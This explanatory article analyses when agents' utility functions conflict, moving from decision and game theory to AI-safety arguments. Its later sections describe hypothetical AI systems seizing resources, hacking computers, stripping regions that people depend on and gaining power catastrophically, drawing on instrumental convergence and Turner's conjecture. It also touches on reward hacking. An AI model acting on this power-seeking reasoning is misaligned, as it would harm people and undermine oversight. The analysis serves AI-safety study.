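# Why complex utility functions conflict, and when shared or unrelated values soften the conflict

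## What it means for two utility functions to conflict

In decision theory, a utility function assigns numbers to outcomes to represent what an agent prefers, including how it trades off risks. An agent is anything that chooses between options to pursue goals, such as a person, company, government or computer program. Two agents with different utility functions often need the same energy, land or influence, and some writers, mostly in the study of artificial intelligence, have argued that agents with reasonably complex goals cannot avoid conflict. "Conflict" can mean anything from a difference in taste to a war, so the argument must be judged separately for each meaning.

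### Utility functions and their scales

Utility theory derives numbers from preferences. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes and any two lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if these comparisons meet six conditions, some function gives a higher number to whatever the agent prefers, and a lottery's number is the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers.

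The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) lists the conditions an agent's preferences must meet to be represented by a utility function. Completeness means that, given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If it instead preferred C to A, a trader could charge it a small fee to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A back for C. The remaining conditions concern gambles. The agent cares only about the overall odds of each outcome, not how many draws produce them. It prefers a higher chance of the better prize. It is indifferent to replacing an item in a lottery with one it likes equally well. Finally, for any outcome it ranks between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good to it.

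That last condition gives a way to find the numbers. For example, two agents might share 100 units of energy, where each unit can make one paperclip or one stamp. One agent makes paperclips and cares only about how many paperclips exist, and the other makes stamps and cares only about how many stamps exist. We assign the paperclip maker's best outcome, 100 paperclips, a utility of 1, and its worst, none, a utility of 0. We then offer it a choice between 50 paperclips for certain and a gamble that yields 100 with probability p and otherwise none, and adjust p until the agent is indifferent. If that happens at p = 0.5, then 50 paperclips have a utility of 0.5. If p also equals the fraction of 100 paperclips offered for every other quantity, utility rises in proportion to the count. A more cautious paperclip maker might be indifferent only at p = 0.7, in which case the first 50 paperclips have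 a utility of 0.7 and the second 50 add only 0.3.

The end points 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If u is a utility function for an agent, so is au + b, for any constant b and any positive constant a, because both functions rank all outcomes and lotteries in the same order. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit similarly changes the readings without changing the temperatures. The paperclip maker will make the same choices whether its outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

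One agent's numbers therefore cannot be compared directly with another's. If both agents score one point per item, every full use of the energy gives a total of 100. If the paperclip maker's scores are then multiplied by 1,000, the total is highest when the paperclip maker gets everything, although neither agent has changed. Shoham and Leyton-Brown compare this to receiving payments in two currencies without knowing the exchange rate. Ten of one currency and three of the other are still better than nine and three at any rate. Pareto optimality does not require an exchange rate either, because an outcome is Pareto-optimal when nobody can improve it for one agent without making it worse for another. A rate is needed to say that the stamp maker loses more than the paperclip maker gains.

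People disagree about how well the model fits real agents. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the assumption that utility functions can represent human preferences, partly because people hold incommensurable values, meaning values with no common measure. If a person can neither rank a career against a friendship nor call them equal, their preferences fail the completeness condition and the theorem does not apply. The opposite worry is that the model fits too easily. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* notes that almost anything can be described as maximising some utility function, and separates that trivial point from substantive predictions, such as the prediction that AI systems will behave more like utility maximisers as they become more capable. An argument about conflict needs a utility function that helps predict what the agent will do.

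### Disagreement, conflict of interest and costly conflict

Two agents disagree when they rank some pair of options in opposite order. The paperclip maker prefers a 60–40 split of the units in its favor to a 40–60 split, and the stamp maker prefers the reverse. One such pair is enough for them to disagree, and it may have no practical importance. Suppose a second generator let each agent have 100 units of its own. Both would rank that outcome first. They would still disagree about the 60–40 and 40–60 splits, but neither would have a reason to press for either one.

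A conflict of interest is a stronger condition, in which no available outcome is best for both agents. With a single stock of 100 units, the paperclip maker and the stamp maker each do best with all of it, and they can't both have it. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren, 2019) formally defines a conflict of interest as a situation where no combination of the agents' actions maximises every agent's utility at once.

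The definition applies however large or small the stakes are. In an example from Kampik and colleagues, two vehicles reach a bottleneck that only one can pass at a time. Each scores 1 for going first. The slower vehicle scores 0.9 if it waits for the faster one, and the faster scores 0.8 if it waits for the slower, while a crash counts as infinitely bad for both. Their interests conflict, but waiting would lose either vehicle only 0.1 or 0.2, far less than a crash would. The strict definition also covers cases in which one agent would have to accept a large loss to bring another slightly closer to its ideal, which most societies would not consider worth a quarrel. Kampik and colleagues therefore add a looser test, based on whether the other agents find an action acceptable under values that they share.

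Two agents can also have a conflict of interest over one choice without having one over everything they do. *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents* (2024) models this by measuring the conflict between two agents' goals separately for each "problem area". The paperclip maker and the stamp maker compete for energy, but the paperclip maker has no stake in the design on the stamps if it doesn't affect how much energy goes into them.

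Costly conflict is fighting, sabotage or an arms race that uses up value the agents could have divided. Suppose the two agents fight over the 100 units, and the fight destroys 30, leaving the paperclip maker with 45 and the stamp maker with 25. A peaceful split of 60 and 40 would have left both better off. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence, defines conflict as costly when all the agents involved prefer some other outcome to the one that came about. Taken literally, this definition also covers accidents, such as when two drivers who want only to get past each other swerve the same way.

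A conflict of interest does not automatically lead to costly conflict. The paperclip maker and the stamp maker have the same conflict of interest whether they divide the energy peacefully or burn a third of it. Which one happens depends on how they bargain.

### From identical to opposed payoffs

Game theorists place pairs of agents on a spectrum according to how their payoffs move together. At one end are common-payoff games, in which any given combination of actions gives all players the same payoff. Shoham and Leyton-Brown give the example of two drivers approaching each other in a country without traffic rules. The drivers need to choose the same side of the road, but it doesn't matter which, so they have to coordinate but have no conflict of interest. Two equally efficient paperclip makers that care only about the total number of paperclips in the world also have no conflict of interest,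 because neither cares which of them gets the energy.

Constant-sum games, better known as zero-sum games, are at the other end. The two payoffs always add up to the same amount, so one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the textbook case, two players each show heads or tails. One takes both coins if they match, and the other takes both if they differ. The paperclip maker and the stamp maker also look like they are in a constant-sum game, as long as they use every unit of energy, because 100 and 0, 70 and 30, and 50 and 50 all sum to 100.

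But rescaling one player's utilities, for example by multiplying them by 1,000, makes the sum vary between outcomes without changing the game. *“Zero Sum” is a misnomer*, another forum post, proposes a description that still holds after rescaling. If each player's utility is plotted on its own axis, the outcomes of such a game lie on a straight line that slopes downwards. The post suggests calling these games "completely adversarial", meaning that no possible outcome is better than another for one player without being worse for the other.

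The same post warns that a fixed stock of resources does not necessarily make a game zero-sum. The payoffs in a game are utilities, so both agents may be able to gain even when each can get more of the 100 units of energy only by taking it from the other. If both agents are cautious and each values half the energy at 0.7, both prefer an even split to a coin toss for the whole stock, which is worth 0.5 to each. If utility is instead proportional to output, but the agents could have the fight that burns 30 units, the game is still not completely adversarial, because there are outcomes both want to avoid. For the game to stay adversarial whatever anyone destroys, the stamp maker would have to be replaced with an agent that wants as few paperclips as possible. Clifton considers such purely spiteful agents, who may lose nothing by fighting, and thinks they are unlikely.

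Most pairs of agents lie between the two extremes, in what game theorists call mixed-motive games. Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues describe agents in these games as having "different but overlapping preferences". Overlap is the degree to which two agents value the same outcomes, so that a gain for one is a gain for the other. A couple who want to see different films but would much rather go together have a lot of overlap, but also a conflict of interest.

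There is no agreed way to measure how much two utility functions conflict. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* discusses several options. One is the sum of the players' utilities, which changes whenever someone rescales one of them. Another is their covariance, which is positive when the two utilities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. Covariance also depends on the units, but dividing it by the spread of each player's utilities removes them and gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The correlation still depends on which outcomes one counts and how probable one takes each to be. The post's preferred measure compares what each player wants with the total for everyone, though the post does not present it as the final answer.

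### Three meanings of "orthogonal"

Writers often describe two agents' goals as "orthogonal". This can mean that the goals are statistically independent, so knowing one agent's utilities gives no information about the other's. For example, someone who learns only that a world contains many paperclips, and so pleases the paperclip maker, has learned nothing about how many stamps it contains. "Orthogonal" can also mean that the goals are separable, meaning that they draw on different resources, so pursuing one doesn't affect the other. If paperclips needed only sunlight and stamps needed only tidal power, the goals would be separable.

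The best-known use of "orthogonal" describes the relation between a single agent's intelligence and its goal, rather than between two utility functions. Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower version that excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the wish to be less efficient. He concludes that high intelligence alone gives no grounds for presuming that an agent is moral.

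Separable goals remove a conflict of interest altogether, since each agent can have its best outcome without affecting what the other needs. Independent goals might soften a conflict without removing it. The paperclip maker has nothing against stamps and would not use resources just to destroy them, but it may still want the energy that goes into making them. The orthogonality thesis does not soften conflict, and at most it removes the hope that sufficiently intelligent agents would come to want the same things merely because they are intelligent.

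### The claim and the meaning of "reasonably complex"

The claim examined here is that any two agents with reasonably complex utility functions will have a conflict of interest. Their goals will differ somewhere, and both will want scarce resources, so each does worse when the other gets its way. The strongest form of the claim adds that the agents will actively compete, and perhaps fight.

Published versions of the claim that utility functions conflict differ in strength. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) makes a mild claim about people, that a single AI very probably cannot be maximally aligned with any two people at once because at least some of their desires or values will conflict. *Game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility* starts from the stronger idea that unaligned agents will eventually compete for power as they become more capable.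 The stronger versions rest on the argument that resources and power are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares, in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, have tried to make that argument precise.

"Reasonably complex" has at least three possible meanings. A utility function may be complex because it depends on many features of the world that the agent values separately. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2018) deals with objectives of this sort, which are independent and cannot be reduced to a single measure. Or the function may take a long description to write down. This kind of complexity has an upper limit, since Armstrong points out that an agent whose goal took five planets' worth of material to describe could not function as an intelligent being. Or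 the agent may be hard to satisfy, with no simple point at which it has enough. The essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* observes that some desires are inherently satiable, so further gains quickly lose their value. A utility function made up entirely of such desires would not be complex in this third sense, however many it contained.

The paperclip maker shows how much these meanings can differ. It values one thing, and its goal can be stated in one short sentence, but no amount of energy would be enough for it. A person who wants a home, good health, a few friends and time to read has a utility function with more parts and a much longer description, but may need only a modest share of the world's resources to be nearly content.

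## How often randomly chosen utility functions disagree

Two agents disagree if they rank at least one pair of options in opposite order. If they each rank three options at random, their rankings match one time in six. With ten options, they match about once in 3.6 million tries. Agents that can also choose between gambles have infinitely many options, so even those with very similar goals almost always disagree about something.

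### Why different utility functions almost always disagree

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for reinforcement learning in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, which are set by a reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each situation, possibly at random, and the reward function ranks policies by the average total reward they bring. Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when designers can safely train a system on an imperfect substitute for the reward function they care about. They call two reward functions "hackable" if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The definition is symmetric, so it also describes disagreement between two agents.

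Two reward functions never disagree if one is trivial, meaning that it values all policies equally, or if the two are equivalent, meaning that they put all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues proved that all other pairs disagree when the set of policies contains an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and every slight variation on it. The set of all policies meets this condition, and so does the set of policies that come within some fixed margin of the best. Ruling out bad policies therefore does not get rid of the disagreement.

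A reward function adds a fixed reward each time an agent takes a given action in a given situation, so a policy's value depends on how often it leads to each action in each situation. If we plot policies by these frequencies, value under each reward function rises fastest in one constant direction. Unless two functions share exactly the same direction, some step raises value under one and lowers it under the other. For example, suppose one agent scores a point for every paperclip, and another scores a point for every paperclip and every stamp. Both gain from extra paperclips, but if a change adds one paperclip and removes two stamps, the first agent gains a point and the second loses one.

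The same thing happens with utilities and gambles. The previous section described two paperclip makers that value 50 paperclips at 0.5 and 0.7, on a scale where 100 paperclips are worth 1. If we offer them a choice between 50 paperclips for certain and a 60% chance of 100, the first takes the gamble and the second, which is more cautious, takes the 50. They disagree even though both care only about paperclips and always prefer more of them.

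Agents with identical goals can also disagree because they have different beliefs. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theorem to two agents that share a reward function but predict the effects of actions differently. Again, if the set of policies contains an open set, the agents rank some pair of policies in opposite order, unless their predictions lead to the same ranking of all policies or one agent considers all policies equally good.

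None of these results requires complex goals or sets a minimum size for the disagreement. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and suggest ignoring reversals below some threshold. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* develops a version of this idea for agents with different beliefs. In two of its examples, where a policy's value can range from 0 to 10, the agents hold opposite preferences by margins of about 0.3 and 2, but the strict definition puts both examples in the same category.

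The paper also derives a limit on the size of such disagreements, which is higher when the agents plan further ahead because small differences in prediction accumulate. Suppose the two agents' probabilities for what happens next never differ by more than 0.001. If they plan about ten steps ahead, they cannot hold opposite preferences that are both stronger than about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 10. If they plan about a hundred steps ahead, the limit is about 9 on a scale from 0 to 100.

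### The exception for a limited set of options

Agents with different goals can avoid disagreement when they choose from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room at one point. If the robot scores a point each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the two never rank a pair of combinations in opposite order. If the robot scores only for the attic, it prefers cleaning only the attic to cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse.

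Skalse and colleagues proved that, for any finite set of policies, every reward function has such a partial match, meaning another reward function that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it but never reverses its preferences. If a reward function is changed gradually until it reverses a preference between two policies, it must at some point value the two equally, and there it has dropped a distinction without reversing one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a small gap in the theorem, which fails if all the policies lie on a single line when plotted by how often they lead to each action. Along a line, a reward function can only rise, fall or stay flat, so any two functions that aren't flat must rank the policies in either the same order or opposite orders.

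These partial matches depend on ties. The robot that ignores the kitchen never disagrees with the owner because it is indifferent wherever they might have disagreed. Two agents that are never indifferent must either have identical rankings or disagree somewhere. If we draw utilities at random from a continuous range, ties have zero probability. Disagreement also returns when the choices include gambles. The robot prefers a 50% chance of cleaning the attic to cleaning the kitchen for certain, and the owner prefers the reverse.

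In practice, however, only a few options may matter. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also calls the definition "particularly strict", and proves one of its guarantees for just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy according to the substitute reward function. The two reward functions may disagree about many other policies without affecting that guarantee.

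### Why more options can make compromise cheaper

A simple model can show how much utility agents can lose when they disagree. This calculation is illustrative, not a published result. Suppose there are n outcomes, and each agent's utility for each outcome is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

The chance that the agents share a favourite is 1/n, because the second agent is equally likely to prefer any of the n outcomes, whichever one the first prefers. With 100 outcomes, they have a conflict of interest 99% of the time. If one agent gets its favourite, the other in effect gets a random outcome, worth 0.5 to it on average.

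But the agents could instead choose the outcome that gives the worse-off agent as much as possible. The chance that an agent values a given outcome at 0.9 or more is one in ten, so the chance that both do is one in a hundred. Among 100 outcomes, on average one is worth at least 0.9 to both. More generally, the chance that both agents value an outcome within s of the maximum is s², and the chance that none of the n outcomes is this good is (1 − s²)ⁿ. Integrating that expression over s from 0 to 1 shows that the worse-off agent falls short of the maximum of 1 by slightly less than 0.5√(π/n) on average.

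| Number of outcomes | Chance of a shared favourite | Average utility of an agent's own favourite | Average utility of the best compromise for the worse-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

In this model, when there are more outcomes to choose from, the agents are more likely to have a conflict of interest but give up less by compromising. With four outcomes, the worse-off agent gives up about 0.2 in utility compared with its favourite outcome. With 10,000, it gives up less than 0.01.

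Most of the disagreements also concern outcomes that neither agent has any reason to choose. One hundred outcomes form 4,950 pairs, and the agents disagree about roughly half of them. But on average only about five of the outcomes are Pareto-optimal, and each of the others is worse for both agents than some alternative. The agents rank the Pareto-optimal outcomes in exactly opposite order, but five outcomes form only ten pairs.

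Compromise is harder when more agents have to accept the same outcome. With 10,000 outcomes, the worst-off of three agents gets an average utility of about 0.96 under the best compromise, but the worst-off of ten gets only about 0.62.

### A check against the smallest games

We can compare the first row of the table with a classification of games in which two players each choose between two actions. Each game has four possible outcomes, which each player ranks from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), without ties. In 1966, Anatol Rapoport and Melvyn Guyer found that there are 78 such games, ignoring how the players and actions are labelled. *Every Normal-Form Game Has a Pareto-Optimal Nonmyopic Equilibrium* (Brams and Ismail, 2021) reports that 21 of the 78 have an outcome that both players rank first, and calls these "no-conflict games".

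That is 27% of the games, slightly more than the 25% in the model. The figures differ because the classification counts each game once, while random rankings produce some games more often than others. A game that looks the same to both players comes up half as often as one that doesn't, and games that look the same to both make up a larger share of the no-conflict group than of the remaining games.

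Brams and Ismail found that 45 of the other 57 games have a good compromise, an outcome that gives each player at least its second choice. Including the 21 no-conflict games, 66 of the 78 games (85%) have such an outcome. Random rankings would produce one 83% of the time. In the remaining 12 games, even the best compromise leaves one player with its second-worst outcome.

Williams calculated that giving each player a third action raises the number of games from 78 to nearly two billion. The larger games have nine outcomes, so players who ranked them at random would share a favourite in only one game out of nine.

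Two players can prefer the same outcome and still fail to reach it. In the Stag Hunt, both hunters would most like to catch a stag together, but each can catch a hare alone, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone does worst. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025) counts this as a no-conflict game but shows that the hunters may still choose hares. In one version, hunting the stag alone scores −100, while the other outcomes score between 2 and 4. A hunter should then choose the stag only if they think the other is at least 98% likely to do the same. If the shared stag is instead worth 100 and hunting it alone scores 1, just over 2% is enough.

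Rankings also don't show how much the players lose by compromising. A second choice may be almost as good as the first or almost as bad as the last, and the classification doesn't distinguish between the two cases.

### What counts as a random utility function

Agents lose little by compromising in the model above, but that result depends on how we draw their utilities. Each agent there values a tenth of all outcomes at 0.9 or more, so there are many good ones to choose from. Suppose instead that most outcomes are mediocre and a few are superb. In an exponential distribution, for example, utility has no upper limit, and raising the threshold by one point makes outcomes above it about 2.7 times rarer.

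With 100 outcomes drawn this way, an agent's favourite is worth 5.2 points on average, but the best compromise gives the worse-off agent 2.6, and this ratio of one half stays the same however many outcomes we add. Averaged over the two agents, the compromise is worth no more than tossing a coin to decide who gets its favourite. In the original model with 100 outcomes, the compromise is worth 0.93 on average and the coin toss 0.75. Agents that care mainly about rare, exceptional outcomes therefore gain much less from compromising.

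In writing about AI, a "random utility function" can also mean a randomly drawn computer program that takes a description of an outcome and returns a number. Each extra bit of length halves a program's probability of being drawn.

Two agents may then draw the same program. If the most likely program has a probability of one in eight, both agents draw it one time in 64, so the chance of a shared favourite outcome no longer falls towards zero as the number of outcomes grows. The agents may also draw exact opposites, because a small addition to a program that counts paperclips makes it return the negative of the count.

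A short program also cannot give 10,000 outcomes unrelated scores, because listing that many scores would take a long program. It has to follow a simple rule, such as counting paperclips, which gives similar outcomes similar scores. This leaves fewer different compromises. If the 10,000 outcomes fall into ten groups, and each agent values all outcomes in a group equally, the agents effectively have ten options. If the utilities of the groups are independent and uniform, the best compromise is worth about 0.73 to the worse-off agent rather than 0.99.

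Agents whose utilities are drawn independently for each outcome thus have goals that are about as complex as possible, meaning that they take a long description to write down. In the uniform model, this complexity makes compromise easier because it creates many chances for an outcome to suit both agents. But evolution and upbringing shape people's goals, and training shapes those of AI systems, so their values may overlap much more or much less than either random model implies.

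### Adding a shared budget

The model also assumes that all outcomes are available and that the agents can identify the best compromise and keep to it. Most importantly, it leaves out shared limits on resources. It treats one agent's liking for an outcome as unrelated to whether the other likes it, but when both agents draw on the same limited resources, outcomes that are good for one tend to be bad for the other.

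The paperclip maker and the stamp maker share 100 units of energy. If they use all of it in whole units, there are 101 ways to divide it. If utility also rises in proportion to output, one agent's favourite division is worth 0 to the other, rather than 0.5, and the best compromise is worth 0.5 to each. Dividing the energy into 10,000 smaller units creates about a hundred times as many outcomes, but the best compromise is still worth 0.5. The correlation between the agents' utilities is −1 across the worlds they can create by using all the energy, even though the two goals may be independent across all conceivable worlds.

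## Why limited resources make unrelated goals compete

The paperclip maker and the stamp maker don't mind each other's products, but each does best when the other gets no energy. Four conditions are enough to produce this result, and agents with simple goals can meet them.

### The argument in four premises

1. More resources serve each agent's goal better.
2. Both goals can use the same resources, and nobody can use the same unit twice.
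3. The goals differ, so neither agent values what the other would make.
4. Each agent can affect how much the other gets.

The agents' interests therefore conflict, because any energy used to make stamps could have been used to make paperclips. The agents need not dislike each other, and the premises don't determine whether they will fight.

The first premise fails if a finite amount is enough for each agent. Suppose each paperclip or stamp takes one unit of energy to make, and there are 100 units. If the paperclip maker wants 30 paperclips and the stamp maker wants 70 stamps, there is enough for both. But satiable goals can still conflict. If the agents want 80 paperclips and 40 stamps, they are 20 units short.

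The second premise is that the agents need the same resources and that one agent's use leaves less for the others. Goals that draw on different resources are separable, so the agents have nothing to compete for. Agents can also share a resource without loss if many can use it at once. For example, two agents can both use a design for a more efficient machine, because copying it takes nothing from the original owner. An agent might still keep the design secret to gain an advantage in getting energy, but then energy is the scarce resource.

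Without the third premise, both agents might be paperclip makers that don't care which of them gets the energy. This indifference requires them to want the same outcomes, not just describe their goals in the same words. If each agent's goal is "that I own as many paperclips as possible", they are rivals. Such goals are called indexical because they refer to whoever holds them.

The fourth premise fails if the agents live on separate planets and cannot reach each other. Each then uses its own energy and gets the best outcome available to it. If only the paperclip maker can reach the other planet, the conflict of interest remains, but the stamp maker can do nothing about it.

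### Omohundro and Bostrom on acquiring resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would try to acquire resources. His abstract, in Self-Aware Systems' *Paper on the Basic AI Drives* (2007), also describes a drive to use them efficiently. Efficiency reduces competition if the agents are easily satisfied. But if the paperclip maker learns to make two paperclips from each unit of energy instead of one, every further unit is worth twice as much to it.

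*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, Self-Aware Systems, 2013) describes a robot that wants only to play good chess. It needs computers to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, even though chess harms nobody. Omohundro adds that such systems will prefer to get resources early, to use them for longer and to keep others from using them. An agent might therefore take energy that it doesn't need yet.

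He also considers systems that have been copied many times. Losing one copy matters less when others can continue its work, but each copy will usually still want to preserve itself because it is more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'. So two agents with the same goal could compete if neither trusted the other to keep it.

Bostrom (2012) generalised the argument as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these are useful for almost any final goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists time, space, matter and free energy as resources that an agent could turn into more hardware, backups and protection. It adds that these intermediate goals may be the only values most superintelligences share. That would give them little reason to cooperate,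 since each would want the resources for itself.

Some goals that seem to need few resources could use many. Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, speculated that a system asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers. One proof would be enough, but more computers would speed up the search or make it more likely to succeed. The first premise can therefore hold even for a goal with a clear end point.

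### Why an agent strips a region it does not care about

Critics have argued that advanced AI systems would have no reason to take what people need. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite the physicist Frank Tipler, who thinks resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone, and Mark Waser, who argues that cooperation and trade are also useful for almost any goal. To test such claims, Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model of an agent that acts in several places at once.

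The model divides the universe into regions, each with its own state. At each step, the agent chooses an action for every region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state. The regions affect one another only through the resources the agent moves between them.

The agent divides a pool of resources among the regions, without giving the same resource to two regions at once. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Those actions may use up resources, return them or produce new ones. After each step, the new pool consists of the resources the agent held back plus those the regions yield. A resource can be energy, matter or a technology that the agent needs to turn one material into another.

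The agent values each region's final state separately and adds up those values. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the agent indifferent to a region if it gives every possible state of that region the same value. For example, the paperclip maker might be indifferent to the region where the stamp maker lives. It then has no reason to damage the region for its own sake, but also no reason to preserve it.

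The proofs use what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a "cheap lunch", a plan for one region that may need resources to start but eventually replaces them and produces something new. Their example is solar panels, which eventually collect as much energy as it took to make them. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there needs only resources that the agent's best strategy leaves unused, then some equally good strategy includes the cheap lunch. Extra resources never make the agent worse off in this model, because it can leave them unused.

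A second theorem gives conditions under which the agent must take resources. Suppose the paperclip maker can make at most 100 paperclips without using anything from the stamp maker's region, but a cheap lunch there would supply enough energy to make 140. Every optimal strategy then extracts resources from that region.

A third theorem shows that an agent's mild concern for others is not always enough to protect them. Suppose the difference between the best and worst states of the stamp maker's region is worth 30 paperclips to the paperclip maker. The paperclip maker still extracts resources, since 140 is more than 100 plus 30. If the difference were worth 50 paperclips, the theorem would no longer guarantee extraction.

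These theorems show only that the agent takes something, which could be harmless, such as sunlight from an empty roof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares get a more drastic result from an example they call the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of positions marked 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can spend a unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or the reverse. It wants as many 1s as possible, and it may care more about some regions than others.

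Suppose two regions have ten positions each. The agent cares only about the first, which contains ten 0s, while the second contains a pattern that the residents there like. The agent does best by burning all ten positions in the second region and using the energy to turn the ten 0s into 1s, since leaving some of the pattern intact would result in fewer 1s. In general, the agent burns all or all but one of the positions in the region it ignores, provided the other regions contain at least as many 0s as that region has positions. If the first region started with only six 0s, the agent would need six units of energy and could leave four positions alone.

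The residents may be no better off even if the agent cares about their region. An agent that also values 1s there leaves at most one 0, either burning the others or changing them into 1s. Residents who wanted alternating 0s and 1s lose their pattern either way. For them to benefit, the agent has to value something close to what they value.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer Tipler. Even if the agent can get far more energy in space, it gains from taking the Earth's energy too, unless taking it would use up more than it yields. They estimate that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day, and that the living matter on it holds about ten times that amount in chemical energy. They accept Waser's point about cooperation only where trade gives the agent more than force would, and they doubt that this would hold for a machine much more powerful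 than humanity as a whole.

Their answer depends on how much resistance the agent meets. If the paperclip maker could seize 40 units of energy from the stamp maker only by using 50, the plan would not be a "cheap lunch" and the theorems would not apply. The model has no second agent that plans its own defence. It includes other agents only as part of a region's behaviour, which the first agent is assumed to predict. It also gives the agent unlimited reasoning ability and counts only the final state of the universe, so the agent loses nothing by taking longer to gather resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge the first two of these limits and suggest models with several agents for further work.

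### Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture

In his catastrophic convergence conjecture, the AI safety researcher Alexander Turner proposes that if an agent's goals are not aligned with ours, its best strategies will tend to cause a catastrophe for us, because those strategies involve gaining power. Turner defines a catastrophe for an agent as something that destroys that agent's ability to get what it wants.

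An asteroid strike would be a catastrophe for almost every agent on Earth, whatever its goals. A paperclip maximiser that took over the world would cause a similar loss for everyone except itself. In Turner's example of a settlement, someone seizes the land, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner gains options, including giving the land back, while the old owner loses them and can do almost nothing with the land. This can happen even if the old owner doesn't mind what the new owner wants the land for.

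The conjecture allows exceptions. Some goals are not aligned with ours, but an agent would best achieve them by doing nothing. An agent that valued our suffering would cause a catastrophe out of malice rather than a need for power. Turner also limits the claim to complex environments such as the real world, so an agent that plays perfect noughts and crosses is not a counterexample.

Two agents that seek power for its own sake can conflict even if their reward functions are identical. Each is rewarded for being able to achieve many different things, so each can gain by taking resources from the other. Turner expects the same to apply to most agents that want power only as a means to other goals. Researchers have since studied this in two-agent settings by using POWER, a formal measure of how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over many goals.

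Turner has also warned that he first presented the conjecture as if a reward function described an agent's goal. He now thinks that rewards shape a system's behaviour during training but need not become its goal. Knowing which strategy would earn the most reward may therefore be of little help in predicting what a trained system will try to do.

### What complexity adds

Since the paperclip maker's simple goal already meets the four premises, complexity can at most make them more likely to hold. The following calculation is illustrative, not a published result. Suppose each agent values k separate features of the world, such as a clean river or a large library. Each feature needs a given resource with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The chance that an agent needs the resource for at least one feature is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, and the chance that both agents need it is (1 − 0.9ᵏ)².

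The last column of the table gives the chance that the agents value at least one of the same features, if each picks its k features at random from a list of 1,000.

| Features each agent values (k) | Chance that one agent needs the resource | Chance that both need it | Chance of at least one shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.34 |
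| 50 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Agents that each value one feature rarely need the same resource, while agents that each value 50 almost always do. This supports the idea that agents with complex goals are more likely to need the same resource. If that resource is too scarce to supply both agents, their interests conflict.

But if an agent gives all its features equal weight, the average share of its utility that depends on the resource stays at 10%, whatever the value of k. An agent with one feature has a 10% chance of depending on the resource completely. An agent with 50 features almost certainly depends on it for something, but about three times in four the share is between 6% and 14%. Complex agents are therefore almost certain to compete over this resource, but usually with only a small part of their utility at stake.

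Unequal weights can change this. If one of the 50 features accounts for 90% of the agent's utility, the agent is nearly as single-minded as the paperclip maker. The features may also depend on the same things. For example, losing a home may harm someone's career, hobbies and friendships.

Shared features also matter only if they carry enough weight. Suppose two agents control 100 hectares of land and both value forest, wherever it is and whoever planted it. If each values a hectare of forest more than a hectare for its own use, both want the whole area to be forest and their interests don't conflict. If each values a hectare for its own use slightly more, each would most like to have all the land for itself, even though both still value forest.

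The probability of 0.1 suits a specialised resource, such as a rare metal, but nearly everything an agent might want to do requires energy. If the probability were 0.95, two agents with one feature each would both need the resource 90% of the time, so extra features could raise that figure only slightly. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument is about general-purpose resources like energy, so it does not depend on agents having complex goals.

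### Whether randomly drawn goals favour resources

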